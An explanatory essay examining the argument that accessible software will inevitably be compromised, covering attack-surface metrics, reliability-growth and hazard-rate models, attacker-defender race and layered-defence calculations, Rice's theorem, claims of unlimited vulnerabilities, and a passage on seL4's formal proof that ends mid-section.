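# Whether accessible software will inevitably be compromised: the argument from attack surface and time

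## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Computer security is the practice of stopping people from using software or its data against the owner's wishes. A system's security policy is the owner's set of rules about who may do what. A compromise is a breach of that policy, such as an intruder reading customer files or running his own program on the server. A failed attempt is not a compromise. Security is harder because software often has to deal with strangers. A web server answers anyone who sends it a request, and a mail program opens messages from people its user has never met.

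The argument from attack surface and time holds that nobody can keep accessible software safe forever, because attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. Software is accessible, or reachable, when someone outside the owner's control can deliver input to it. That input may arrive over a network or inside a document, update or component that the software accepts from elsewhere, so disconnecting a computer from the internet does not by itself make its software inaccessible. The attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can send data to the system, take data from it or influence it.

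### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Software of any real size contains vulnerabilities, or flaws: defects that let someone break the security policy.
2. Reachable software gives outsiders chances to find those flaws and use them.
3. The attempts go on for as long as the software stays reachable.
4. The chance of success does not fall fast enough, as time passes, to save the system.
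5. Therefore compromise is certain, given enough time.

People who state the argument in conversation tend to leave out the fourth premise, which matters most. Repeated attacks alone do not make compromise certain. If a thousand attackers send the same malformed request to a server that rejects it, they learn no more than one attacker would. A maker who repairs flaws faster than outsiders find them may also reduce the danger year after year. A system's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it will be compromised, given that it has not been so far. The conclusion follows only if that rate does not fall toward zero too quickly.

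Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion describes only what happens over unlimited time. A system with a steady 1 percent chance of compromise each year is certain to be compromised eventually, but an owner who plans to retire it after ten years faces a chance of just under 10 percent, and the chance does not pass one in two until year 69. A system with a steady 50 percent chance each year has about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years. The conclusion is the same for both systems, so an owner cannot use it to work out which of the two he has.

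### From a flaw to a break-in

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), treat a vulnerability as everything a program can do that its makers did not intend. One example is a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft fixed in 2002. The browser should have checked the length of a piece of text inside a web page, processed it normally up to 512 characters, and stopped with an error if it was longer. The check was missing, so a longer text could carry a small program that the browser would run.

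An attacker could email the overlong text inside a message formatted as a web page. When the victim opened or previewed the message in Outlook Express, the program passed the page to the browser component that displays such pages, which ran the attacker's code. According to Howard and colleagues, the victim had to be able to receive email from the attacker, and the computer had to have the "Run ActiveX Controls" setting switched on for that class of email.

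A programmer introduces a flaw like this, often years before anyone notices it. The maker, an outside researcher or a criminal then finds it, and what happens next depends greatly on which of them does. Once disclosed, the flaw usually gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, which held more than 327,000 entries by April 2026. The maker publishes a patch, as Microsoft did here with its security bulletin MS02-005. The patch protects a computer only once its owner installs it, and until then attackers can use it as a hint about where to look.

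Exploitation can happen at any point in this sequence. An exploit is working code or input that makes use of a vulnerability, and anyone who knows of the flaw can try to write one. If attackers use a flaw before the software's maker has published a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. If there is evidence that attackers have used a flaw against real victims, or "in the wild", it may be added to a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, such as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

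### Four conclusions that pass for one

"It will be hacked" can mean any of these:

- Outsiders will attack the system.
- The system contains an exploitable flaw.
- Somebody will exploit that flaw somewhere.
- Somebody will compromise this installation.

Every unpatched copy of the affected browser had the flaw, a missing check, whether or not anyone knew about it, but that doesn't show that anyone exploited it. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that attackers may leave a flaw alone because nobody has discovered it or because an easier route achieves the same result, and the catalogues of exploited flaws are far shorter than the lists of known ones. Even if attackers had exploited the flaw heavily elsewhere, they could not have used it against a computer whose owner had switched off ActiveX controls for mail or had installed the patch before the first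 hostile message arrived. Somebody with a stolen password can also compromise an installation whose software has no flaw at all.

Evidence for one of these statements therefore does not establish the others. A server log full of hostile requests shows that attacks happen, but it is weak evidence that any of them will work.

### Measuring the attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing tried to turn Howard's informal notion of attack surface into something countable. They were dissatisfied with the two usual ways of judging whether a new release was safer than the last. Counting known bugs misses the undiscovered ones, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and treats trivial and disastrous bugs alike. Counting security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is set up. Howard and his colleagues proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, along three dimensions: the processes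 and data that an attacker wants to control or can use along the way, the channels and protocols through which the attacker reaches them, and the access rights that restrict the attacker.

For Windows, they chose 20 kinds of feature and gave each a weight. A network socket with a program listening on it counts 1.0. A named pipe, another channel between programs, counts 0.8 because outsiders generally cannot reach it over the internet. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service that does both counts 2.1. The measure is the sum of the weights of all these features on the machine.

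Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3 in its default state and 395.4 after an administrator worked through the security checklist. The same exercise lowered the Windows 2000 score from 342.2 to 305.1. The researchers found it somewhat encouraging that machines locked down in this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server. Windows 2000 came with that server already running, and many people whose machines caught Code Red or Nimda, another worm, didn't know they had a web server, including one of the researchers.

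Howard and colleagues acknowledge that this support is anecdotal and that the total adds up unlike things. A machine with many open sockets and no weak file permissions can score the same as one with no open sockets and many weak file permissions, although the two are open to different attacks. Comparing totals makes sense between versions or configurations of one system that face the same threats, but they warn that ranking Windows against Linux this way would be "a big mistake".

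Pratyusa Manadhata and Wing later built a more systematic metric, which Manadhata set out in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2008). It covers the points where data enters or leaves the program's code, the channels an outsider can connect to, and the stored data items an outsider can read or write. Each resource is weighted by the damage an attacker could do through it divided by the effort needed to reach it. The metric uses privilege to estimate damage and access rights to estimate effort. A routine that runs with full control of the machine and accepts input from anyone therefore adds more than one that runs with few privileges and accepts input only from logged-in administrators. The metric keeps a separate total for each of the three kinds of resource, which avoids some of the adding of unlike things.

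Neither metric counts flaws or yields a probability. A server with one entry point has a small attack surface, but if the code behind it is careless, the first malformed message may compromise it, while a server with hundreds of entry points may have sound code behind every one. Howard and colleagues list it as an advantage that their method spares analysts from assigning probabilities to attacks, but the argument needs those probabilities. A large attack surface supports the second premise, that outsiders get plenty of chances, but the first and fourth premises need other support.

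### Who has held the strong claim

Public figures have usually stated the conclusion without the premises. In a keynote speech at the RSA Conference, a large security meeting, on 1 March 2012, Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, said there were only two types of company, "those that have been hacked, and those that will be" (Associated Press, 2012; date from eWeek's *FBI Director: Information Sharing Is Key to Battling Cyber-Crime*, 2012). In the same year Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, said that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in". O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, a page from a security handbook, calls this remark the core of the assume-breach approach.

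Microsoft adopted that phrase for its own cloud services. Microsoft's *Red Teaming*, published on 11 November 2014, announced a white paper on the company's "Assume Breach" strategy, in which one team of employees attacks its live systems while another tries to detect and stop them. The company's documentation says the strategy treats major security events "not as a matter of if, but when". The US government followed with Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on 12 May 2021. The order moves federal agencies to what CISA's *Executive Order on Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* calls a zero-trust architecture, in which no user or device is trusted just because it is inside the network. This model "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred", according to the passage quoted in Illumio's *Operationalizing the Biden Administration's Cybersecurity Executive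 Order with Zero Trust*. Amendments in June 2025 left the order's core mandates in place, according to Carahsoft's *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*.

These statements support the argument less than they seem to. Microsoft and the executive order describe an assumption for planning. Microsoft calls assume breach "a mindset" and says the strategy did not arise from any breach of its own cloud services. It makes sense to rehearse for an event that is unlikely in any given year if the event would be ruinous and rehearsing costs little. Mueller did make a prediction, but it was about companies, which are much bigger targets than single installations. If a firm has 5,000 computers, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised within a year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is more than 99 percent.

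People sometimes move from saying that an attack is inevitable to saying that a breach is inevitable within a single sentence. In iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, a security manager named Walton recommends assuming breach over preventing it, arguing that an attack is inevitable. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not make a breach inevitable.

### A prediction without a deadline

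Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, objects that the strong claim, however it is worded, is a prediction with no time limit, which observations can confirm but never refute. A break-in proves that a system was not permanently safe, but a system that has never been broken into may still be broken into later. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone convinced that a guesser will eventually get it can reply that the break-in is still to come, and can give the same reply every year.

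Changing "will" to "can" leaves the claim close to empty, since it then means only that whatever nobody has made impossible remains possible. Some writers still call a system insecure if a bad outcome can happen at all, and Herley quotes a textbook that merges the two words by saying attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual defence is that attacks by computer cost almost nothing, so somebody will do whatever is possible. Conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" are compatible with any result. The same is true of Hayden's remark, because if a system survives, perhaps nobody wanted to get in badly enough.

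Herley was writing mainly about security advice, where he saw a practical problem. If nothing can show that a precaution is unnecessary, the list of precautions only grows. A user who follows the advice to have a separate strong password for each of 100 accounts has to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same asymmetry. It proposes that claims of security should develop as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do, through counterexamples that refute them and force a better version. On this view, unlike "this system will fall one day", "this system is secure" is a respectable claim because one successful attack would refute it.

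Still, a claim that no observation could refute may be true, and there may be good reasons to believe it. Nobody doubts that a healthy woman of thirty will eventually die, even though her being alive on any given day doesn't refute that prediction. This confidence comes from death rates, which people have measured over definite periods and which could have turned out differently. Defenders of the argument from attack surface and time can support it in the same way if they specify a population and a date. For example, they could predict that intruders will break into at least half of a particular set of a thousand servers within five years, and a count at the end of that period could show the prediction to be false.

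## When the probability of compromise reaches one

The argument's fourth premise, that the chance of success does not fall fast enough to save the system, amounts to a condition on the hazard rate. Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t. A system that has lasted until t gets through the next short interval dt with probability 1 − h(t)dt. To last until a later time T, it has to get through every one of these intervals, so their probabilities multiply. For a very short interval, 1 − h(t)dt is practically equal to e^(−h(t)dt), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The result is

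S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

where S(T) is the survival probability, the chance that nobody has compromised the system by time T. The integral is the accumulated hazard. S(T) falls to zero only if the accumulated hazard grows without limit. If it levels off at a finite total H, there is a chance of e^(−H) that nobody ever compromises the system, even if attackers try every day for ever.

A constant hazard of 5 percent a year accumulates to 0.5 after ten years and 2.5 after fifty, so the probability of survival falls to 61 percent and then 8 percent. If the hazard is instead inversely proportional to time, K/t for some constant K, the accumulated hazard by year T is K ln T, counting from the end of year 1 because the formula gives an infinite hazard at time zero. The probability of surviving to year 100 is then 10 percent if K is 0.5 and 79 percent if K is 0.05. A hazard of 0.05/t², counted from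 the same point, never accumulates to more than 0.05, so about 95 percent of such systems are never compromised.

| Hazard per year | Survival to year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.5/t | 32% | 14% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.05/t | 89% | 82% | 79% | 0 |
| 0.05/t² | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Compromise is certain in the first three rows because a logarithm has no upper limit, but in the third row the probability takes about a million years to reach one half. The systems in the last two rows have the same hazard in year 1, and an owner who watched both for a decade would have trouble telling them apart. Whether compromise is certain depends on how the hazard changes in a future too distant for any owner to plan for.

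### How a program gets safer as people find its faults

There is a body of theory on how fast failure rates fall as people use a program and repair it. Engineers developed it for ordinary failures in equipment such as nuclear plant and telephone exchanges. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit on the failure rate that needs only an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start. They assumed that:

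1. removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures;
2. each fault has a fixed failure rate, because the mix of inputs stays the same;
3. as soon as a fault causes a failure, somebody notices and corrects it.

If a fault with failure rate λ is removed as soon as it causes a failure, the chance that it is still in the program at time t is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is therefore λe^(−λt). This is small when λ is high, because the fault has probably been removed by then, and when λ is low, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t. The contribution is largest there and equals 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t).

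A program that starts with 100 faults should thus average at least 27 hours between failures after 1,000 hours of use, and at least 272 hours after 10,000. The program comes close to this limit only if all its faults have failure rates near 1/t, where t is the hours of use so far. If the failure rates are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, the total failure rate is still proportional to 1/t, but lower. For faults spread over five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the limit is about 4.2 times too pessimistic.

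They checked the limit against records from several projects, including a family of telephone switches. The average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the theory guaranteed. It also dropped after long use, apparently because new switches went into service at sites with different settings and call patterns, which activated new faults.

The second and third assumptions are harder to defend when there are attackers, who do not send the usual mix of inputs and have every reason to keep any fault they find to themselves. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when the assumptions fail, though they did not consider attackers. The failure rate jumps when a new kind of input arrives, then falls again. If a fault has to cause several failures before anyone corrects it, the limit is multiplied by that number of failures. A correction that introduces a new fault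 makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault's contribution shrinks with time as the old one's did. These problems raise the curve or delay its fall, but they stop it falling only if they keep recurring.

### Attackers and defenders searching the same code

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the theory to security in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He argued that it holds for any consistently defined class of bug, including bugs that let someone breach a security policy, provided there are enough of them for statistics to work. He also made a stronger claim than Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit, arguing that the failure rate is approximately K/t over a wide range of testing times t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

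Part of this follows from counting. Testers cannot find more bugs than the program had at the start. If the rate of discovery only falls, the current rate is no higher than the average so far, so the current rate multiplied by the testing time cannot exceed the original number of bugs. The rate therefore has an upper limit proportional to 1/t. In an appendix, Anderson uses a method from statistical mechanics to argue that real programs stay close to such a limit for most of their lives. The result holds only while the amount of testing is far below the number of different inputs the program can process. Once testers have tried every input, the failure rate is zero. No one will get that far with an ordinary program, since even a 100-byte message has about 10^240 possible values. But the K/t law cannot support a claim about unlimited time, because it would eventually stop holding.

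The t in Anderson's formula measures testing, which need not grow at the same rate as calendar time. If the total testing done on a program by anyone grows tenfold every decade, the accumulated hazard, K ln t, rises by the same amount each decade. The hazard per calendar year then stays constant, even though the program improves with every test.

Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the cryptographic processors that protect bank card PINs had been around for some twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. The earlier lack of published attacks did not mean that the processors had been well tested.

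Anderson's main conclusion was that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a maker hides the source code, the text that programmers write, and this makes every bug seven times harder to find. A bug that took attackers ten minutes to find now takes over an hour, but the maker's own testers are also seven times less effective, so they leave more of the easy bugs in the program. The two effects cancel, and after 10,000 hours of testing the program runs for about as long between failures as it would with open source code. The theorem assumes that the bugs are numerous, independent and statistically alike, that people discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson compared it to results in economics about ideal auctions, which are useful mainly for identifying the conditions that matter in real ones.

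One departure from these conditions heavily favours the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Together they produce a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker can expect to find one in that time. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding the one the attacker found. The K/t law does not help the defender here, because all the bugs are equally obscure and even a billion hours of testing would reduce the failure rate by only 63 percent.

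Anderson had already illustrated this argument with two characters in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and can test Windows for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to protect the British Army's computers, can draw on 10 million hours a year of other people's testing. After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson understated Brian's disadvantage. He wrote that Brian would have found 100,000 bugs, with a 10 percent chance that Paddy's was among them, but his starting figures give 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance.

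Anderson considered three things that might help Brian. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, but his side still does far less work than Brian's. A single change might remove a large class of bugs, as when a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, blocks all attacks of one type. Or the designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for people to find all its bugs, but Anderson thought commercial pressures made this unlikely.

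The outcome of the story depends on the number of bugs. If the system had ten bugs instead of a million, each just as hard to find, Paddy would need 100 million hours on average to find one. Long-run studies of code are needed to tell whether the number of flaws in real programs is closer to ten or to a million. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* suggests that attackers and defenders often find different bugs. It reported an overlap of 9 percent in young software and only 0.8 percent in mature products. Those figures came from a model that a specialist named Moussouris was about to present, and nobody can count the bugs that attackers keep secret.

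### A race for each flaw

Reliability theory treats every discovery of a flaw as a failure, but for security it matters who finds the flaw. A small model shows the difference. It does not come from a published study, and its round numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose attackers find any given flaw at rate a and defenders find it at rate d. An attacker who finds a flaw first compromises the system, while a defender who finds it first fixes it at once. The chance that a defender finds it first is d/(a + d). If defenders are ten times as fast as attackers, that chance is 10/11, or 91 percent. But the system stays safe only if defenders find every flaw first. With ten flaws and no new code, the chance of that is (10/11)^10, or 39 percent.

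The 39 percent chance of avoiding compromise applies no matter how long the system runs. Once people have found all ten flaws, attackers cannot get in by this route, however long they try. Compromise was therefore more likely than not, but it was not certain.

New code makes the accumulated hazard grow without limit, even if attackers get no better, because developers keep adding flaws. Suppose new versions introduce flaws at random, two a year on average, and attackers find one in eleven of them first. Ten years of releases then add 20/11, or about 1.8, to the accumulated hazard. Counting only those new flaws, the chance of escaping compromise is 16 percent after ten years and about 0.01 percent after fifty.

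| Speed of defenders compared with attackers | Ten flaws, no new code | Two new flaws a year for ten years, counting only those |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10 times | 39% | 16% |
| 100 times | 91% | 82% |

Developers could keep releasing new code and still avoid certain compromise if each year's release introduced half as many flaws as the one before. Two flaws in the first year, one in the second and so on add up to four in total, and the chance that defenders win all those races is 70 percent. Real software may not follow this pattern. Anderson expected newly added code to dominate the reliability of a mature product, and suggested that products may settle into a rough balance in which each cycle's new code cancels the gains from fixing bugs since the previous cycle. In that case the hazard rate does not fall, and the argument from attack surface and time holds.

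The race model understates the risk of compromise because it assumes that a fix takes effect immediately. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM corrected bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Owners then have to install the corrections, and Anderson observed in his later chapter that most attacks over networks used flaws for which a patch already existed. The model also assumes that an attacker who finds a flaw will use it against this system. The attacker may have no interest in the system, so this assumption overstates the risk.

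If a new tool doubles both a and d, the odds in each race stay the same and only the pace changes, in keeping with Anderson's symmetry. But Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that growing investment by both sides can shift the balance. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, it favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this partly to the attacker's freedom to use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed.

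Simple arithmetic shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the two sides search independently and each has a 10 percent chance of knowing about a particular flaw. The chance that only the attacker knows about it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. When further searching raises each side's chance to 50 percent, that figure rises to 25 percent, and when both reach 99 percent, it falls to about 1 percent. These figures apply only to a single moment, however. The attacker may have found several flaws before a defender who now knows about nearly all of them.

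### When attempts repeat and defences are layered

People often support the claim of inevitability with a simpler calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. The formula is correct for independent attempts, such as throws of a die, but attempts on software are mostly not independent.

*So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits, chosen according to the results of automated vulnerability scans. Eight succeeded, all with the same exploit module, ms08_067_netapi. If every attempt had independently had the average 0.65 percent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts on any one machine would almost certainly have succeeded. But this module would have failed every time against a machine without the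 flaw it exploits.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks what would happen if attempts did become independent. He notes that today's automated attacks tend either all to fail or all to succeed against a given target, and that AI might make each attempt different. He weighs these attempts against layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. The saying that attackers need to succeed only once leaves out these layers. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists that saying among the advantages of attack, and the attackers' need to get through every layer among the advantages of defence.

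If each of n layers fails against an attempt with probability p, independently of the others, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. The chance of at least one breach in N attempts is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. If attackers made a million times as many attempts, 17 more layers would be enough to keep the risk from rising. Lohn's central finding is that a small increase in the number or quality of defences can offset an exponential increase in attacks. Still, if the ten layers never change and independent attempts continue, the probability of a breach approaches one, passing 50 percent after about 3,200 attempts.

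An attacker who learns from his failures does much better. In Lohn's second model, a layer stays open once the attacker has found a way past it. If ten layers each fail 5 percent of the time, an attacker who has to pass all ten in a single attempt needs about 10 trillion attempts on average. An attacker who can pass them one after another needs about 190, by Lohn's formula n(1 − p)/p, where n is the number of layers and p is the probability that each one fails.

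Detection protects the defender here, because each of those attempts may give the attacker away. Lohn assumes that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing each attempt, and that after noticing one he removes the attacker and repairs every layer the attacker had broken. In Lohn's main example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts. The chance that any of the attackers gets through is under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each or the rate of detection cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million. If the defender never detected anything, every attacker who kept trying would get in.

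A single campaign by 100,000 attackers covers only a limited time, and Lohn counts an attacker who comes back after discovery as a new one. If 100,000 campaigns arrived every year against the same 15 layers, the hazard would stay near 4.5 percent a year, and a breach would become more likely than not within about 16 years. If the owner instead adds one layer each year, then by the same formula each new layer cuts the yearly hazard by more than 60 percent. The accumulated hazard levels off at about 0.07, which leaves a 93 percent chance that nobody ever gets in. Attackers could undo this only if their number more than doubled every year forever.

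These results depend on the layers being truly independent, and Lohn describes his models as simplifications of real systems. The models also leave out a benefit to the defender, since repairing a layer after catching one attacker may shut out others. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, emphasises a difficulty for the defender in *Core Collapse* (2026), which describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker has to complete every step of a path, but any path will do. In Lohn's models, all attackers face the same layers. If an owner with ten layers at the front has forgotten an old server behind only two, and each layer fails 5 percent of the time, one in 400 attempts through that server will succeed on average, however many layers the owner adds at the front. Lohn himself says that a service exposed directly to the internet may have few lines of defence.

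### One system, a thousand systems and systems without flaws

Small risks add up across a large network, as they did for the firm with 5,000 computers. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 1 percent chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996 percent. One such system faces the same risk over 1,000 years.

Identical systems may not be compromised independently. If all 1,000 run the same program and attackers can get in only through one shared flaw, then either all of them are compromised or none are. If there is a 1 percent chance that somebody finds and uses the flaw this year, the chance of at least one breach is also only 1 percent. The owner should expect to lose ten machines a year on average, the same as if each machine had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised. But with independent risks, the owner will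 probably lose about ten machines every year, while with a shared flaw, the owner will probably lose none for decades and then all 1,000 at once.

Averages also hide differences between systems. Suppose that half the systems in a group have no flaw that an outsider can exploit, and that the other half face a constant hazard of 10 percent a year. The share of the group that remains uncompromised falls toward 50 percent but never below it. About 5 percent of the group is compromised in the first year, but after twenty years the annual rate among the survivors is down to 1.2 percent. The rate falls because most of the vulnerable systems have already been compromised, even though no system has become safer.

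Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, found the same kind of floor in their own theory. If a program has at most one fault, and a 10 percent chance of having it, the chance of running without failure stays at or above 90 percent however long the program runs. They compared this with an older formula that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Under that formula, a program that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of lasting another ten, but only about a 1 percent chance of lasting another thousand, compared with at least 90 percent for the program with a 10 percent chance of one fault.

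In security, the floor applies only to break-ins that exploit flaws in the program, so it does not cover an intruder who uses a stolen password. It also depends on a reason to believe that the program may have no dangerous faults, and Bishop and Bloomfield concede that it is difficult to argue this convincingly.

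## Whether every program must contain a flaw: computability results and machine-checked proofs

A program with no exploitable flaw gives attackers nothing to find, but its owner needs a good reason to believe it has none before relying on that. Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that nobody can have such a reason for any useful system. Others have proved, with a computer checking every step, that real programs meet their specifications.

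### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, a question known as the halting problem. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other questions about what programs do, as opposed to how their text reads. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

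One example of such behaviour is never sending the customer file to a stranger. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program behaves this way. Anyone who wanted to know whether program A stops on a given input could write a new program, T, that runs A on that input, blocks A from sending anything, and publishes the customer file once A stops. T leaks the file exactly when A stops, so the checker's result for T would also show whether A stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every program, the checker cannot exist.

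People sometimes conclude that every program has a flaw, or that nobody can ever know that a program is secure. Neither follows. The theorem says that no single procedure works for all programs, which leaves open what somebody can prove about one of them. Take a server that does only this:

```
repeat for ever:
    read one character from the network
    throw it away
    send the word "received"
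```

Strangers can send this server any characters they like for as long as they like, so the number of possible inputs is infinite. The server has sent nothing before the first character arrives, and each pass through the loop sends only the word "received", so it never sends the customer file, however many passes it makes. This argument covers every possible input, but it assumes that the computer carries out the instructions correctly.

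Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, so a checker can also avoid this limit by sometimes giving no answer. A checker that approves only what it can prove safe will reject some harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one. Programmers can then write their code in a form the checker can handle, or supply a proof with it. Compilers for memory-safe languages take this approach to one class of flaws, in which a program accesses memory outside the space set aside for it.

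### Spring's argument that more flaws always remain

Jonathan Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, accepts that people can prove particular things about particular programs. He nevertheless argues that any modern system in use holds more vulnerabilities than anyone has found. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. A vulnerability is a set of program states that break the security policy. A general method of listing vulnerabilities would need a function that takes any program, input and state and reports whether the state is secure.
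2. To do this, the function would have to know which states the program reaches, and therefore whether the program ever stops. It would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.
3. Turing's result is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, but software with a network connection or a person at a keyboard is effectively such a machine. A slow connection limits how fast data arrives, not how much of it can arrive in the end.
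4. Even a program cut off from all input is too big to search. If it can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory, it has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, while cryptographers consider about 10^77 possibilities safe from exhaustive search.

Spring concludes that nobody can produce useful software without vulnerabilities under the present way of computing. He advises owners to focus on installing patches quickly and building systems that keep working after a break-in. His argument leaves out design flaws, which would add more vulnerabilities, since code that correctly implements a bad design still does the wrong thing.

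The first two steps show that no general method can list vulnerabilities, but not that any vulnerabilities exist. The difficulty is in knowing which states a program reaches, and it would be the same if every one of those states were secure. Spring also treats "undecidable" as though it meant "uncountable", and suggests that an uncountable supply of vulnerabilities would mean there is always another to find. No procedure can decide which programs halt, but the set of halting programs is still countable because every program is a finite text.

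Unlimited input does not make the conclusion follow, as the "received" server shows. The huge number of states in the fourth step would matter if people had to check them one at a time, but a proof can cover many states at once. Spring notes that one statement about a loop can cover all 2^8192 possible contents of a one-kilobyte array. He then imagines a statement like this for every kilobyte of the 3.5 gigabytes and calculates that 10^1,028,912 possible interactions between them would remain, which is far too many to check. That number is 2 to the power of about 3.4 million, the number of ways 3.4 million statements could each turn out true or false. Proving all the statements true leaves only one of those combinations.

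Spring's case is stronger where programs exchange data. According to work he cites, many common formats, including PDF and HTML, are so flexible that no procedure can always tell valid input from invalid. Designers could choose simpler formats for which a program can check every message, but Spring reports that few developers have adopted the tools for this. It is reasonable to expect undiscovered flaws in large programs that nobody has tried to prove correct. But that expectation is based on how people have written software so far, and a team that works differently might avoid such flaws.

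### A program that makes flaws without end

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) set out to prove that vulnerabilities are infinite by building a program that contains infinitely many. Their Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines long and starts with 11 functions, each with one well-known kind of flaw. Every time it runs, it reads a counter, writes and loads a new module with five more flaws, and adds one to the counter.

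The flaws vary with the module number, n. One is code that copies text into a space of 16 + n characters without checking the text's length. The space holds 23 characters in module 7 and 58 in module 42, so an attacker has to adapt an exploit for one before it works on the other. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, or 5,011 after a thousand runs. The total exceeds any proposed maximum C after more than (C − 11)/5 runs.

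The researchers count each module's overflow separately because the CVE rules count by component, and each module is a separate library that somebody could repair without touching the others. This is their reply to the objection that all the overflows come from one careless line in the template, and that correcting it would stop the supply. They also argue that vulnerabilities lie in what a program does when it runs as well as in its text, in reply to critics who might say that the program contains only 11 flaws when it starts. The formal proof uses an idealised machine whose counter has no limit, because the counter on a real computer would run out after about 10.7 billion vulnerabilities.

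If one accepts the counting rules, there is no upper limit on the number of distinct vulnerabilities across all possible software, and no finite database can list them all. This result implies very little about ordinary programs. Someone could use the same method to prove that there are infinitely many harmless components, by writing a program that generates endless modules that only reply "received". Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that their proof does not imply that any individual program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and they say it may still be possible to find and patch all the vulnerabilities in a particular well-engineered program.

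In ordinary business, the closest equivalent to the Factory is a software maker who keeps releasing new code. In the race between attackers and defenders, a steady stream of new flaws was enough to make compromise certain in the long run. Measurements of real software are needed to tell whether makers produce such a stream, because a program deliberately written to be flawed is not evidence of what they do.

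### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best-known attempt to remove flaws by proof is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs isolated from each other. seL4's designers, at an Australian research group then called NICTA, wrote a formal specification of how the kernel should behave. In 2009 they completed a proof that the C code, now about 10,000 lines, behaves exactly as specified. This rules out whole classes of common errors, including the kind of overflow that let attackers into Internet Explorer.

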